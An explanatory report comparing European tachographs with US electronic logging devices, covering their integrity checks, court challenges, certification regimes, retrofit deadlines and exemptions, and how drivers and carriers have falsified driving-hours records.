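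A deliberate change is no harder to make when it alters the check digits, because software can recalculate them. The code for driving is 3 and the code for off duty is 1, so changing a driving entry to off duty lowers the total from 300 to 298. The formula then gives 92, which the software writes in place of A2, and the false entry passes the check. Each line of the file and the file as a whole have their own check values, but the software can recalculate these too because they use similar public formulas.

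The check values can therefore catch corrupted files and careless manual edits, but not entries rewritten by a vendor, a carrier or anyone else who has the file and a few lines of code.

The file does contain one value that depends on a secret, an "authentication value" that the vendor produces with its own private key. The vendor gives FMCSA the matching public key and the means of checking the value. This check is meant to show that the file came from a genuine registered ELD. In FMCSA's example, the vendor signs a selection of values from the file. The signature can reveal changes to those values made by someone without the key, but Appendix A does not require the selection to cover the whole log. Even if it did, the vendor could alter the log before signing it.

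| | ELD check value | ELD authentication value | Tachograph signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret needed to make it | None | Vendor's private key | Private key inside the vehicle unit or card |
| Data covered | Entries, lines and the whole file | Values chosen by the vendor | The downloaded data |
| Accidental damage | Usually detected | Detected in the chosen values | Detected |
| Rewriting by the carrier | Not detected | Detected in the chosen values, if the carrier lacks the key | Detected |
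| Rewriting by the vendor | Not detected | Not detected | Detected, unless the vendor can get the key out of the chip or make the device sign false data |

A dishonest ELD vendor can change its own software, while a dishonest tachograph vendor would have to defeat hardware that a public authority has approved.

### The courts and driver harassment

In 2004, a federal appeals court in Washington criticised FMCSA for doing too little about electronic recorders and asked why it had not even tested existing devices on the road. FMCSA's next attempt was the 2010 rule for carriers with high violation rates. Three drivers and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association challenged that rule in another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit.

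Even drivers who obeyed the limits had reason to object. If 11 of a carrier's 100 drivers broke the limits, the other 89 would have to use recorders too. The devices could also send the carrier almost instant reports of where a truck was and what its driver was doing.

Congress had required that any rule on such devices "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators". In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (Wood, 2011), the court struck down the rule because FMCSA had not considered this requirement. It did not decide whether compulsory recorders violated the constitution. According to Transport Topics' *Court Rejects EOBR Rule*, the court told FMCSA to examine what harassment already occurred, how often, and whether a device that reports to the carrier would make it better or worse. The ruling also removed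 the technical standards for the devices, as FMCSA noted when it proposed new ones in 2014.

After Congress ordered the ELD mandate in 2012, FMCSA held public meetings and surveyed drivers and carriers before it issued the present rule. Under the rule, a carrier harasses a driver if it uses ELD information in a way that it knows, or should know, will make the driver exceed the hours-of-service limits or drive while unfit. Drivers can file a complaint if this happens. Drivers also feared that dispatchers would wake them, so the ELD must be silent or let the driver mute it during rest in the sleeper berth.

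The association sued again and lost in October 2016. It argued that the ELD was not truly automatic, as the law required, because drivers could still lie about unloading or rest. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (Hamilton, 2016), the judge could think of only two ways to prevent such lies, constant video surveillance or sensors on the driver's body, and called both "breathtakingly invasive". Congress had also told FMCSA to consider privacy, so the court found it reasonable to leave some entries to the driver.

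The drivers also argued that the definition of harassment was too narrow. They gave the example of a carrier pressing a driver to continue in dangerous weather, but the court found that the definition already covered this. The drivers then challenged FMCSA's estimates of costs and benefits. The court held that the agency did not need such estimates, because Congress had ordered it to require ELDs, and that its studies were adequate anyway.

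### Is an inspection of the log a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires officials to get a warrant. The drivers argued that compulsory ELDs broke this rule. The Seventh Circuit held that any search by an ELD would be lawful because trucking is a "pervasively regulated industry", in which businesses should expect inspections. It did not decide whether an ELD amounts to a search.

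This exception is narrow. The Supreme Court had applied it to only four industries (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards) and had refused to apply it to hotels. Hamilton included trucking because the federal government had regulated it since 1935, the regulations were extensive, and the work was dangerous to the public. At least six other federal appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion.

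Even in such an industry, inspections without a warrant must serve a substantial public interest and be necessary for the regulations to work, and the rules must limit inspectors as a warrant would. The court accepted that tired drivers were a danger and that false paper logs were common. Inspectors had read paper logs without warrants for generations, and a more reliable log did not make the same inspection unreasonable.

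For the third test, the court relied partly on how little the ELD records. The device stores a truck's position only at intervals and to within about a mile, and the rule gives officers no power to search the rest of the truck. The coarse positions helped the mandate survive in court, but they also make the log weaker evidence of where a truck went. The ruling became final on 12 June 2017, when the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

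### Limits on the use of the data

The department must also take measures to ensure that enforcement officers use ELD data only to check compliance with hours-of-service rules, according to the statute's text on the US government site govinfo. For example, an officer should not use two recorded positions and times to write a speeding ticket.

At the 2016 hearing, one judge asked whether officers might gradually start using the data for other purposes. Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?* reports that the department's lawyer pointed to a policy of 4 December 2015 that limits use of the data to hours of service. The court cited that policy as one of the safeguards that took the place of a warrant.

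Drivers and carriers hold the logs and produce them on request; FMCSA does not store them all centrally. Carriers must keep a backup on a separate device for six months. Enforcement officers may use the logs only to enforce hours-of-service rules. Carriers have a looser duty to protect drivers' privacy "in a manner consistent with sound business practices".

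## Who checks a device before it is sold?

A tachograph or ELD contains software that should stop people falsifying the record, but a carrier buying one or an inspector reading one can't easily tell whether that software works. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of tachograph before it is sold, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own ELDs. Canada's technical standard is close to the American one, but an outside body decides whether a device meets it.

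### Three certificates in Europe

A tachograph manufacturer applies to the type-approval authority of one EU country. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) forbids it to apply for the same model in a second country, so it can't try several authorities and keep the most favourable answer. It can still choose which authority to approach. Its application must include three certificates:

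| Certificate | Who issues it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A certification body that the European Commission has designated | Whether the vehicle unit, motion sensor and cards meet their security targets, for example in identifying users, preventing changes to data and keeping an audit trail |
| Functional | The type-approval authority | Whether the device does what the rules require and copes with its physical surroundings, including electromagnetic interference |
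| Interoperability | A single laboratory under the Commission's authority | Whether the device works with the tachographs or cards it will meet in use |

The laboratory belongs to the Joint Research Centre, which also looks after the European root key. *Smart Tachograph Type-approval guidelines* (Chiaramello, Kunegel and colleagues, 2018), a draft guide for manufacturers and authorities, sets out the order of the steps. The manufacturer first gets the security and functional certificates, then sends them to the laboratory with its request for interoperability tests. The laboratory starts work only when it has a complete tachograph or a complete set of cards. Once the manufacturer has the interoperability certificate, it takes all three certificates to the authority, with as many samples as the authority needs.

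The guide also notes that the interoperability tests do not exercise every cryptographic function, such as the use of link certificates, which connect an old root key to its successor. The functional tests must therefore cover these functions. Otherwise a device could pass and then fail years later, when the root key changes.

A tachograph approval granted in one EU country is valid in all of them. No member country may refuse to register a truck because of its tachograph if the tachograph carries a valid approval mark and installation plaque. Manufacturers therefore don't have to repeat the process in every country, but if one authority wrongly approves a device, the other countries have to accept it too.

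The country that approved a model must withdraw the approval if the model does not comply with the regulation or has a general defect that makes it unsuitable for its purpose. If factory units differ from the approved model, the country must get them corrected and may withdraw the approval. Another country that finds a defect can ask the approving country to act and can ban the model from its own market in the meantime. If the two countries disagree, they have four months to resolve it, after which the Commission has six months to decide.

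### Registration in the United States

An ELD vendor fills in an online form. In a notice in the Federal Register (2015), FMCSA listed the 15 items it would ask for. Five identify the company and its contact person. The other ten describe the product and include a picture, a user's manual, instructions for sending logs to an inspector and a statement of how the vendor tested the device. The list includes neither a sample device nor its source code.

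FMCSA timed people filling in a simulated form and estimated that a vendor with four devices would need 75 minutes, not including time to test the devices. One vendor, Verigo, objected that certification was a significant undertaking, but FMCSA replied that its estimate covered only the form. After registration, the vendor embeds a number from FMCSA in the device, and inspectors' software checks that number.

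FMCSA uses its published test procedure when it investigates a device, so a vendor that skips the procedure risks failing it later, when customers are already using the product.

At one point before enforcement began in December 2017, the register listed products from five suppliers. Neither FMCSA nor any independent body had tested them, according to CCJ's *Vetting of ELDs*. Lockridge (2017), in *ELD Certification*, warned carriers about announcements that a device was "FMCSA certified", because the agency does not certify devices.

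### Why FMCSA chose self-certification

FMCSA gave its reasons for allowing self-certification piecemeal, largely in replies to comments. In the Federal Register notice, it compared ELD vendors with the makers of vehicles and parts, who certify their own products to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator. Both agencies belong to the Department of Transportation, so self-certification was already an established practice there.

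Cost also influenced FMCSA, which said in its 2015 rule that vendors could meet its standards by reprogramming many existing devices at little cost. It rejected a proposal for crash-proof memory as too expensive. It also decided against requiring every ELD to read data from every other make, which would have been complicated and costly. The United States therefore has no equivalent of Europe's interoperability certificate, and a driver who works for two carriers with incompatible ELDs must type in the missing hours or bring a printout.

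Congress had ordered carriers to comply two years after FMCSA published the rule, and no device then on the market met every standard in it. Vendors had to adapt their products and make enough of them within those two years, and compulsory laboratory tests would have taken up some of that time.

FMCSA also wrote the specifications around performance so that vendors could adopt new technology and suit different customers. It expected buyers to do some of the checking. When construction firms worried that dust and vibration would break ELDs, FMCSA replied that the market should drive vendors to make tougher ones. It likewise said that its security rule was a minimum and that vendors could sell devices with more protection.

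### The objections

Few of the critics opposed having a register. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), a trade group for carriers, supported the process. So did the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), the body of North American inspectors that sets roadside enforcement criteria. But CVSA, the parcel carrier FedEx, a coach operators' association and one ELD vendor wanted FMCSA to make its test procedure compulsory. CVSA added that certification must cover resistance to tampering.

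The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association wanted more than a general declaration of compliance. It warned that a vendor could stay on the list without further checks as the rules changed. FMCSA replied that a vendor must submit a statement of how it tested its product, but the vendor writes that statement too.

Continental, whose VDO business sold tachographs in Europe, asked for independent laboratories to test the security of ELDs. It also wanted vendors to prove that users could not get into the software, and predicted that there would be hacked or cloned phone apps that looked just like compliant ones. Continental stood to gain from a rule that favoured sealed hardware, but its warning could still be right. FMCSA answered that banks, governments and retailers already offered secure phone apps. Another vendor, BigRoad, objected that anyone could alter a log and then recalculate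 the ELD's check values. FMCSA replied that the values were meant to stop novices.

FMCSA's comparisons with banks and car makers are weak because a carrier that means to cheat does not want an ELD that keeps accurate records, whereas car buyers want brakes that work and users of a banking app want it to protect their money. Market pressure can therefore produce ELDs durable enough for a building site, but it is less likely to produce accurate ones.

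The Ohio Trucking Association worried that carriers that had bought a registered device in good faith might have to take trucks off the road or replace their equipment if FMCSA later found fault with the device. FMCSA responded by adding a procedure for removing devices from the register, which first gives the vendor a chance to correct the problem. This may save some carriers from replacing a device, but it does not compensate those that still have to.

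Eclipse Software Systems expected the mandate to attract many vendors with no experience of engine computers. It knew of recorders that had disturbed trucks' electrical systems by transmitting on the engine's data network. FMCSA thought customers' demands, industry standards and registration would reduce the risk.

FMCSA (2022) later reopened the question by asking for comments on both certification and the process for removing devices. ATA has since changed its position, and both ATA and CVSA now want third parties to certify ELDs, according to Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*. Overdrive's *FMCSA pins 'CDL mills' problem on self-certification* (2025) reports that FMCSA's head, Derek Barrs, has promised to work towards ending self-certification throughout the agency. Vendors still certify their own ELDs under the vetting changes of December 2025, and a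 commentator quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking called FMCSA's part in those changes "procedural rather than technical".

### Canada's outside certifiers

In Canada, a vendor must prove to independent experts that its device works as required, according to the trucking compliance site Trucksafe. Carriers can therefore trust a listed device more, but Trucksafe notes that the system limits their choice and may raise prices.

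Canada is a useful comparison because its technical requirements are close to the American ones, but it checks devices differently. Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* had 106 certified entries in spring 2026. Canada is a much smaller market than the United States, so its list would probably be shorter whatever the method.

The list also had 55 revoked entries, so certification can be withdrawn, though revocation alone does not prove that a product was fraudulent. Six of the revoked entries belong to one vendor, Samsara, and share a single identifier, so the total probably counts some products several times.

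### How many products are there?

In 1998, Anderson put VDO Kienzle's share of the European tachograph market at about 75% and TVI's at about 25%. Tachographs still used paper charts then, and these figures don't indicate market shares today.

FMCSA expected a fairly small American market too. Its 2015 paperwork estimate assumed 22 vendors with four devices each, or 88 devices, a number it considered deliberately high. On 12 November 2026, it removed 133 entries from the register. It had revoked 121, and vendors had withdrawn the other 12, according to Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. The removals alone were about 50% more than the 88 devices FMCSA had assumed for the whole market.

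But an entry on the register is not the same as a product. One vendor, Aireld Technologies, had four entries for its AirELD, as a revocation notice from FMCSA shows:

- Android phones with the Xirgo 6300 adapter
- Apple phones with the Xirgo 6300 adapter
- Android phones with the PT30 adapter
- Apple phones with the PT30 adapter.

One product thus had four entries, one for each combination of two kinds of phone and two adapters. According to the list in Heavy Duty Trucking, the nine entries that FMCSA revoked on that occasion came from only six vendors. One of the other five vendors, UTrucking, also used the model name PT30. Truck Drivers US's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Removes 14 ELDs From Registered List* shows that Club ELD used the name too, with separate entries for Android and Apple phones.

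The Canadian list also has multiple entries from the same vendor. Seven vendors account for one alphabetical run of 25 certified entries, and ISAAC Instruments has 12 of them.

A count of vendors can be misleading because several brands may share an owner and vendors sometimes change their names. Dragon ELD and Action ELD shared an address and ownership with a third brand, Phoenix ELD, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). HOST ELD was formerly Factor ELD.

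Counting adapters instead would produce the opposite error, because the vendor's software determines whether anyone can erase driving time. FMCSA would have to compare the programs to find out how many distinct products there are.

### What a test before sale can miss

A laboratory tests one version of a device, but the manufacturer can change the software afterwards. In Europe, it must notify the authority before it applies any change to software or hardware. Under the European Commission's rules, the authority can respond in three ways:

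- For a minor change, it revises the approval documents.
- For a substantial change, it may order new tests before it extends the approval.
- If the change requires a new security or interoperability certificate, the manufacturer needs a new type approval.

American vendors update their entries on the register when they "deem it necessary", in the words of the Federal Register notice, and certify the new version themselves.

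Suppose a manufacturer adds a hidden menu that lets the driver pause the recording. A European authority would refuse to approve the change if the manufacturer described it honestly, but a dishonest manufacturer could call it a minor repair or not report it. Although the approving country must be able to check that production units match the approved model, it would find the menu only if it examined the new software closely. The European rule therefore works well against careless changes and makes secret changes illegal, but it can't guarantee that anyone will detect the secret ones.

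ELDs are harder to test because so much of the system can run on the vendor's server. Lockridge reports that in November 2026, FMCSA alleged that some providers had let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time. A laboratory could test the app and adapter thoroughly without discovering such a service. ATA and CVSA want registered devices to be audited and monitored as well as certified by a third party, but only the auditing and monitoring would be likely to catch a support line like this.

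An outside test can also be no stricter than the standard it applies. A laboratory testing against Appendix A would have to pass an ELD even if the vendor could rewrite its log without leaving a trace.

Testers may look for the wrong things. When Europe was planning the digital tachograph, some hoped that a security evaluation scheme called ITSEC would show whether the equipment was fit for purpose. Anderson doubted that the scheme was ready, because the institutions involved were used to evaluating military computers for NATO. Their early criteria for smartcards emphasised keeping the chip's design secret, although attackers could buy microscopes and examine the chip. He found the payment company Visa's criteria much more convincing.

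Europe requires further security tests after approval, at least every two years. The certification body checks that people with publicly available knowledge cannot exploit known vulnerabilities. If it finds a problem in a device already on the market, the approving country must make sure the problem is fixed, and can withdraw the approval. But organised cheats may know more than the public. Anderson expected well-funded attacks on future devices and cited an operator with more than 500 trucks and over a dozen tachograph convictions. Even when a truck has an approved tachograph, its driver can still try to interfere with the sensor.

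### Delay and concentration

The European rule on updates delays security fixes as well as harmful changes. A manufacturer that discovers a security hole must notify the authority before issuing a fix, and may need a new certificate. Drivers who know about the hole can exploit it in the meantime. An American vendor can issue a fix immediately.

The first devices of a new generation are also harder to test, because there are few others to test them with. The European Commission wrote an exceptional procedure for the first interoperability certificates for smart tachographs. EU countries can also authorise road trials of tachographs that do not yet have approval, so manufacturers can learn from real use while they wait.

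Prior approval probably makes it harder for small firms to enter the market. Tests cost money however few units a firm sells. A firm that makes only motion sensors must also supply the authority with approved versions of the other parts of a working tachograph.

Approval was one reason two firms dominated the European market in 1998. Another was that fitting a different make of tachograph to an existing truck required custom engineering, so a newcomer had little hope of selling to owners of trucks already on the road. One vendor told Anderson that it repaired 20,000 units in a year but made only 19 replacement sales. Other firms were able and willing to compete, since manufacturers in five countries built prototypes of a digital tachograph when the EU funded them.

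Anderson feared that several inexperienced vendors entering the market at once would make tachographs less reliable and leave inspectors less familiar with the equipment. Eclipse made a similar prediction about American ELDs 16 years later.

The Canadian list suggests that outside testing need not lead to a market of two firms, since 25 consecutive entries include seven vendors. No American rule required outside checks, but Lockridge reported in 2017 that one vendor, EROAD, was using a third-party verification programme to reassure its customers. This evidence weakens the case that independent tests would have shut out most ELD vendors, although it is little guide to the cost for the smallest firms.

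Self-certification creates burdens too, but they come later and fall on carriers rather than vendors. A vendor can register four ELDs in little more than an hour. If FMCSA revokes them, every carrier that uses them must go back to paper logs or logging software and has up to 60 days to replace them. A carrier with 200 trucks may have to buy and install 200 devices and retrain its drivers, even if it chose the ELD in good faith from FMCSA's list.

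## How did the mandates reach old and exempt vehicles?

A government can require recorders only in new trucks or also in trucks already on the road. A rule for new trucks is simpler, because the factory fits the device and the buyer pays for it with the truck. But if trucks last about ten years, the rule reaches only about a tenth of the fleet each year. A retrofit rule can cover the whole fleet by a single date, but every owner must buy a device and take the truck out of service while a workshop fits it.

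When Europe introduced digital tachographs in May 2006, it required them only in new vehicles, so owners could keep the paper-chart tachographs in their older trucks. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson puts the changeover at 14 years, longer than the life of a typical truck. EU law let paper-chart trucks work across borders until the end of 2024.

### One day, two trucks

A truck with a paper-chart tachograph has no slot for a driver card, so a carrier with one such truck and one with a digital tachograph could split a driver's day between two records.

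Suppose a driver drives the digital truck from 06:00 to 10:30, then takes out the card, hands the truck to a colleague and puts a fresh chart in the paper-chart truck. The driver drives the second truck from 10:45 to 15:15, takes a 45-minute break and drives again from 16:00 to 18:30.

The card shows four and a half hours of driving, and the chart shows seven with a proper break in the middle. Each record looks legal on its own, but the driver has driven for 11.5 hours, 1.5 more than EU law allows on even the longest day. The driver also paused for only 15 minutes at 10:30, when the law required 45.

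Drivers had already used this trick with two paper charts. Anderson argues that a driver with two charts might show an inspector the wrong one by mistake, while a chart and a card are hard to mix up. A driver in a paper-chart truck must also show any driver card they hold, so an inspector can uncover the fraud by comparing the two, although the driver can claim not to have a card.

Anderson also suspected that some carriers bought digital tachographs early because they were easier to cheat. About 20% of the fleet had them by 2008, which he thought was rather more than one would expect. But this is weak evidence, because if trucks last ten years, normal replacement from May 2006 would have reached 20% by May 2008.

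Old and new driver cards work in both old and new digital vehicle units, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, so one card can still record the whole day when a driver switches between generations of digital tachograph. The fraud therefore needs a paper-chart truck, and some are still in use. Norway, which applies the EU rules, allows them in domestic transport, according to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *New requirements applying to tachographs*.

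### Europe turns to retrofits

In 2020 the EU changed the law to require version 2 of the smart tachograph in many vehicles already on the road.

| Vehicles | Deadline for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Newly registered trucks and coaches | From 21 August 2023 |
| Trucks and coaches used abroad with a paper-chart or first-generation digital tachograph | 31 December 2024 |
| Trucks and coaches used abroad with version 1 of the smart tachograph | 18 August 2025 |
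| Goods vehicles above 2.5 tonnes used abroad | From 1 July 2026 |

The European Union's Regulation 165/2014 counts the two retrofit deadlines for heavy vehicles from when the detailed technical specifications took effect, in August 2021. The first deadline was three years after the end of that year, at the end of 2024. The second was four years after the specifications took effect, in August 2025.

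Both deadlines apply only to vehicles operating in an EU country other than the one where they are registered, so a Polish truck that never leaves Poland can keep its old tachograph. This limit fits one purpose of version 2, which is to record border crossings so that inspectors can check the rules on cabotage (domestic haulage by a foreign carrier) and on the pay and conditions of drivers sent to work abroad. However, it also lets domestic fleets keep old devices, even though tired drivers are just as dangerous there.

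In July 2026, the weight threshold for the tachograph rules fell from 3.5 to 2.5 tonnes for goods vehicles used in international transport or cabotage. The change brings in many vans, whatever their age. Britain applies a similar rule under its trade agreement with the EU. The British Department for Transport corrected a notice that had wrongly limited the van requirement to newly registered vehicles.

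Some vans that cross borders remain exempt. A plumber taking tools to a job abroad does not need a tachograph if the trip is for the plumber's own business and driving is not the main part of the work, according to the British notice to workshops *Approved tachograph centre special notice 02-26* (2026). Because a courier in an identical van does need one, an inspector has to find out what the driver does for a living before deciding whether a missing tachograph is an offence.

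EU countries can also exempt some kinds of domestic transport, and Britain has kept similar powers. Since 1 June 2026, it has exempted zero-emission goods vehicles between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes. Electric and gas-powered goods vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes are also exempt if they stay within 100 km of the operator's base. Both exemptions apply only within Great Britain.

### Shortages and grace periods

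Manufacturers did not have enough version 2 tachographs ready for the first deadline. The day before, IRU, the international association of road hauliers, warned that many new trucks and coaches could not be fitted with one in time. IRU's *Introduction of Smart Tachograph 2* (2023) records that individual countries had begun to let carriers register and use new vehicles with version 1.

The Commission could not postpone the date, because the European Parliament and the Council had set it in law and had given the Commission no power to make exceptions. It told national officials so in October, according to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2023), but enforcement was up to the member countries. Later that month it proposed a common grace period. Countries could give owners of vehicles registered by the end of the year until 18 August 2025 to fit version 2, as IRU's *EU Commission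 offers reasonable grace period given tachograph 2 shortage* (2023) reports. Countries agreed not to fully enforce the original date.

In March 2024, the European Commission's *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2 in vehicles operating in a Member State* estimated that several hundred thousand vehicles needed new tachographs by the end of that year, and several hundred thousand more by August 2025. The Commission wanted carriers to replace the device at its regular two-yearly inspection, which it estimated could save close to 80% of the vehicles an extra workshop visit.

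The estimate follows from the lengths of the two retrofit periods. Owners of the oldest devices had 16 months, from August 2023 to December 2024. With an inspection every 24 months, about two-thirds of their vehicles would be due for one in that period. Owners of version 1 devices had 24 months, so nearly all of their vehicles would be due. If the two groups were the same size, the average share due for an inspection would be 83%.

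Manufacturers told the European Commission that supply was no longer a problem. But carriers were having their old tachographs inspected and keeping them, which pushed replacements towards the deadline. On 18 December 2024, 13 days before the deadline, national officials agreed to another grace period. Until 28 February 2025, inspectors would explain the rule to non-compliant carriers instead of penalising them, according to the Commission's *Summary Report* (2024).

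The August 2025 deadline passed more smoothly. The next day IRU, the carriers' own association, announced that EU trucking companies had met it (DevelopmentAid, *EU trucking companies meet smart tachograph deadline after delays*). Inspectors had not yet had time to check many trucks.

Vans had no general grace period in July 2026. trans.iNFO's *Van tachograph rules now enforced but one in three fleets is not* (2026) reports a survey by Kienzle Automotive, a German supplier of tachographs and vehicle-tracking systems. In June, 78% of respondents had said they were well or very well prepared, but more than a third of the affected firms had not finished fitting tachographs by the deadline, and 15.6% had not started.

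Kienzle surveyed 116 of its customers in the spring and invited them to take part again in June. The percentages from the second round all fit a group of only 32 firms, in which 15.6% would be five firms. The survey therefore shows that some firms missed the deadline, but it is weak evidence of the share across Europe.

### Tachographs sold before the satellite check was ready

Version 2 was supposed to authenticate satellite positions with Galileo's OSNMA service, but the law required the tachographs almost two years before the service became operational. The European Commission therefore allowed "transitional" tachographs in Regulation 2023/980, which manufacturers built to the test version of OSNMA. These tachographs needed a software update containing new cryptographic material to authenticate the operational signals.

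Until the update, a transitional unit flags every valid satellite position as authenticated without checking it. Inspectors can interpret the flag correctly only if they know which software the unit runs, so the Commission committed to publishing a list of the transitional versions. The unit can still log jamming and some other attacks.

In the first wave of retrofits, carriers replaced old tachographs by December 2024, partly to get more trustworthy records, but OSNMA did not become operational until July 2025. Their trucks therefore recorded border crossings automatically, but without authenticated positions.

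Regulation 2023/980 let manufacturers keep supplying transitional units for newly registered vehicles until five months after OSNMA became operational, a period that ended on 24 December 2025. In May 2026, Northern Ireland's Driver and Vehicle Agency warned in *Approved Tachograph Centre Special Notice SN No 01-2026* (2026) that technicians were still fitting transitional units to vehicles registered after the cut-off. The agency told workshops to report any such units they had fitted and threatened disciplinary action or prosecution.

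The cut-off does not apply to vehicles registered before it, so a British workshop retrofitting a 2022 van in summer 2026 could still legally install a transitional unit.

ESPORG (2023), an association for secure truck parking, noted that the final regulation also dropped a requirement for owners to update their existing units. The Commission could still add one later if updates proved practical or if people found ways to manipulate the devices.

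In *Well Equipped for Europe* (2025), Continental announced an OSNMA version of its tachograph, the DTCO 4.1a. It promised owners of the transitional DTCO 4.1 a software update with the same functions from summer 2025, when the first of those units were due for their two-yearly inspection. Stoneridge, another manufacturer, also made an update available, according to trans.iNFO's *Stoneridge launches updated smart 2 tachograph with OSNMA security feature*.

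Some updates then became compulsory because of a separate security problem. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists vulnerable software in the DTCO 4.1 and in four revisions of one Stoneridge model, the SE5000-8.1. Workshops must replace the DTCO software from 15 July 2026 and the Stoneridge software from 1 September, no later than the next periodic inspection. The new DTCO version, 4.1b, probably also includes OSNMA, since it follows 4.1a. If so, the security fix will gradually convert the old transitional units.

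Manufacturers and carriers disagree about who should pay for mandatory tachograph security updates. Stoneridge is covering the cost of its updates, but Continental's tachograph business, now called AUMOVIO, requires a paid voucher, according to trans.iNFO's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*. IRU argues that carriers bought approved devices in good faith and should not pay to repair flaws found later. The Polish hauliers' association TLP wants free updates, refunds and compensation for the extra workshop time.

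### Why America could cover most trucks at once

The American mandate applied to both old and new trucks from 18 December 2017. This was practical because an ELD is an add-on that a carrier can install without asking a workshop to replace a sensor, calibrate the device or seal it. This simpler design also leaves the ELD's record less well protected than a tachograph's.

Carriers that were using automatic on-board recording devices, an older type of recorder, before 18 December 2017 could keep them until 16 December 2019. These devices followed a 1988 federal standard and had to record a position only when the driver changed duty status. The extension spared early adopters from replacing working equipment immediately, but for two years inspectors had to deal with paper logs, old recorders and ELDs.

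America also had a grace period. From the first day of the mandate, inspectors could cite a driver for not having an ELD, but CVSA did not apply its out-of-service criteria to the violation until 1 April 2018.

### Drivers who can stay on paper

The main American exemptions cover drivers who rarely need a detailed log and trucks that may not supply the necessary data:

- **Short-haul drivers** can use time records kept by the carrier if they stay within 150 nautical miles (about 173 ordinary miles) of their base and return within 14 hours.
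- **Occasional users** can keep paper logs if they need a log on no more than eight days in any 30.
- **Drivers delivering a vehicle** can use paper if the vehicle they are driving is itself the cargo.
- **Drivers of trucks with pre-2000 engines** can use paper because many of these engines lack the electronics an ELD needs.

The driving limits still apply to all exempt vehicles. In 2020, FMCSA widened the short-haul exemption from its previous limits of 100 nautical miles and 12 hours. Congress has also repeatedly barred the agency from spending money to enforce the ELD rule against livestock haulers.

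Drivers can combine the first two exemptions. A delivery driver who normally works near home can fill in a paper log on a day with a longer trip, but needs an ELD on the ninth such day within 30 days. An inspector would struggle to count these days at the roadside, because drivers have to produce logs for only the current day and the previous seven. The carrier's records can show the full count.

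Exemptions can also recreate Europe's problem of mixed fleets. A driver could spend the morning in a truck with an ELD and the afternoon in a 1998 truck with a paper log. The driver must combine both periods in one record, but the ELD cannot detect driving in the older truck.

FMCSA bases the exemption for old engines on the age of the engine, so a newer truck with a rebuilt 1999 engine can qualify. This may also make old engines more valuable to owners who want to avoid an ELD. Prices alone would not prove that, because these engines also predate stricter emissions rules, and many owners find them simpler to repair. Sales of new truck bodies designed for old engines had already grown strongly before the ELD mandate took effect, mainly because of the emissions rules.

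This exemption should matter less each year as old trucks wear out, but FMCSA has reaffirmed it. USDOT's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering* (2026) lists that decision among measures to support truck drivers.

### Trucks from other countries

The EU's retrofit duty covers vehicles registered in its member countries. The AETR, a 1970 United Nations agreement on the work of crews in international road transport, sets the main rules for trucks from many neighbouring countries, including Turkey and Ukraine. On journeys between the EU and one of these countries, the AETR governs the driver's hours for the whole trip. Since June 2010, its non-EU members have had to put digital tachographs in new vehicles used for international transport.

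A truck from a country outside both the EU and the AETR must follow the AETR's rules on hours while in the area the agreement covers. But the countries it enters may let the driver fill in daily sheets by hand instead of using a tachograph. This avoids turning away every truck without European equipment, but handwritten sheets are much easier to falsify.

The United States applies its ELD rule to Canadian and Mexican drivers while they are in the country, with the same exemptions American drivers get. Hours driven before crossing the border count towards the American limits, so drivers must bring a record of them. Many Mexican trucks only shuttle goods across the border, and their drivers can use the short-haul exemption.

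Canada has its own ELD mandate, which also covers American trucks on Canadian roads. A carrier operating in both countries therefore needs a device that is on FMCSA's register and has passed Canada's independent certification.

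## How are tachograph records falsified?

The clearest breakdown of tachograph fraud dates from the 1990s, when tachographs used paper charts. Britain's Vehicle Inspectorate classified 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences, 854 of drivers and 206 of carriers. Anderson used these figures in his study of the planned digital system.

| Type of offence | Drivers | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fraud, without tampering | 68% | 71% |
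| Interference with the power supply, sensor signal, cables or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the instrument, mostly by false calibration | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

Some procedural frauds were improvised. A normally honest driver who was running late might set the clock wrong to simulate a rest, or pass off a hitch-hiker as a co-driver. An alert officer had a good chance of catching such tricks at the roadside.

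Drivers who interfered with the supply mostly cut the power or the sensor signal. On one truck, many drivers cut the tachograph's power even though this also disabled the anti-lock brakes, which were on the same circuit.

### Ghosting

The more organised procedural frauds needed the carrier's help. Anderson's example of ghosting is a carrier with premises in Dundee and Southampton that sends one truck in each direction every day. The trip is about 800 km and takes about ten hours, which is too long for one driver to do daily, so the carrier should employ four drivers.

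It employs two instead. One sets off from each end, and they meet on the way at Penrith, in the north of England. There they swap trucks, put in fresh charts and drive home. Each driver now has two charts a day but shows only one of them. If an officer stops the Southampton driver on Wednesday afternoon, the charts look like this:

| Day | What the driver drove | The chart the driver shows |
|---|---|---|
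| Monday | Southampton to Penrith and back | Penrith to Southampton |
| Tuesday | Southampton to Penrith and back | Southampton to Penrith |
| Wednesday | Southampton to Penrith and back | Penrith to Southampton |

The driver appears to have done half a day's driving on Tuesday, slept in Penrith and driven home on Wednesday. Every trace on the three charts is genuine, and the tachograph worked correctly. The officer can uncover the fraud only by finding the hidden charts or comparing the visible ones with other records, such as fuel receipts or pay records. The carrier holds many of these, and Anderson remarks that they may be lost in a convenient office fire when the authorities ask for them.

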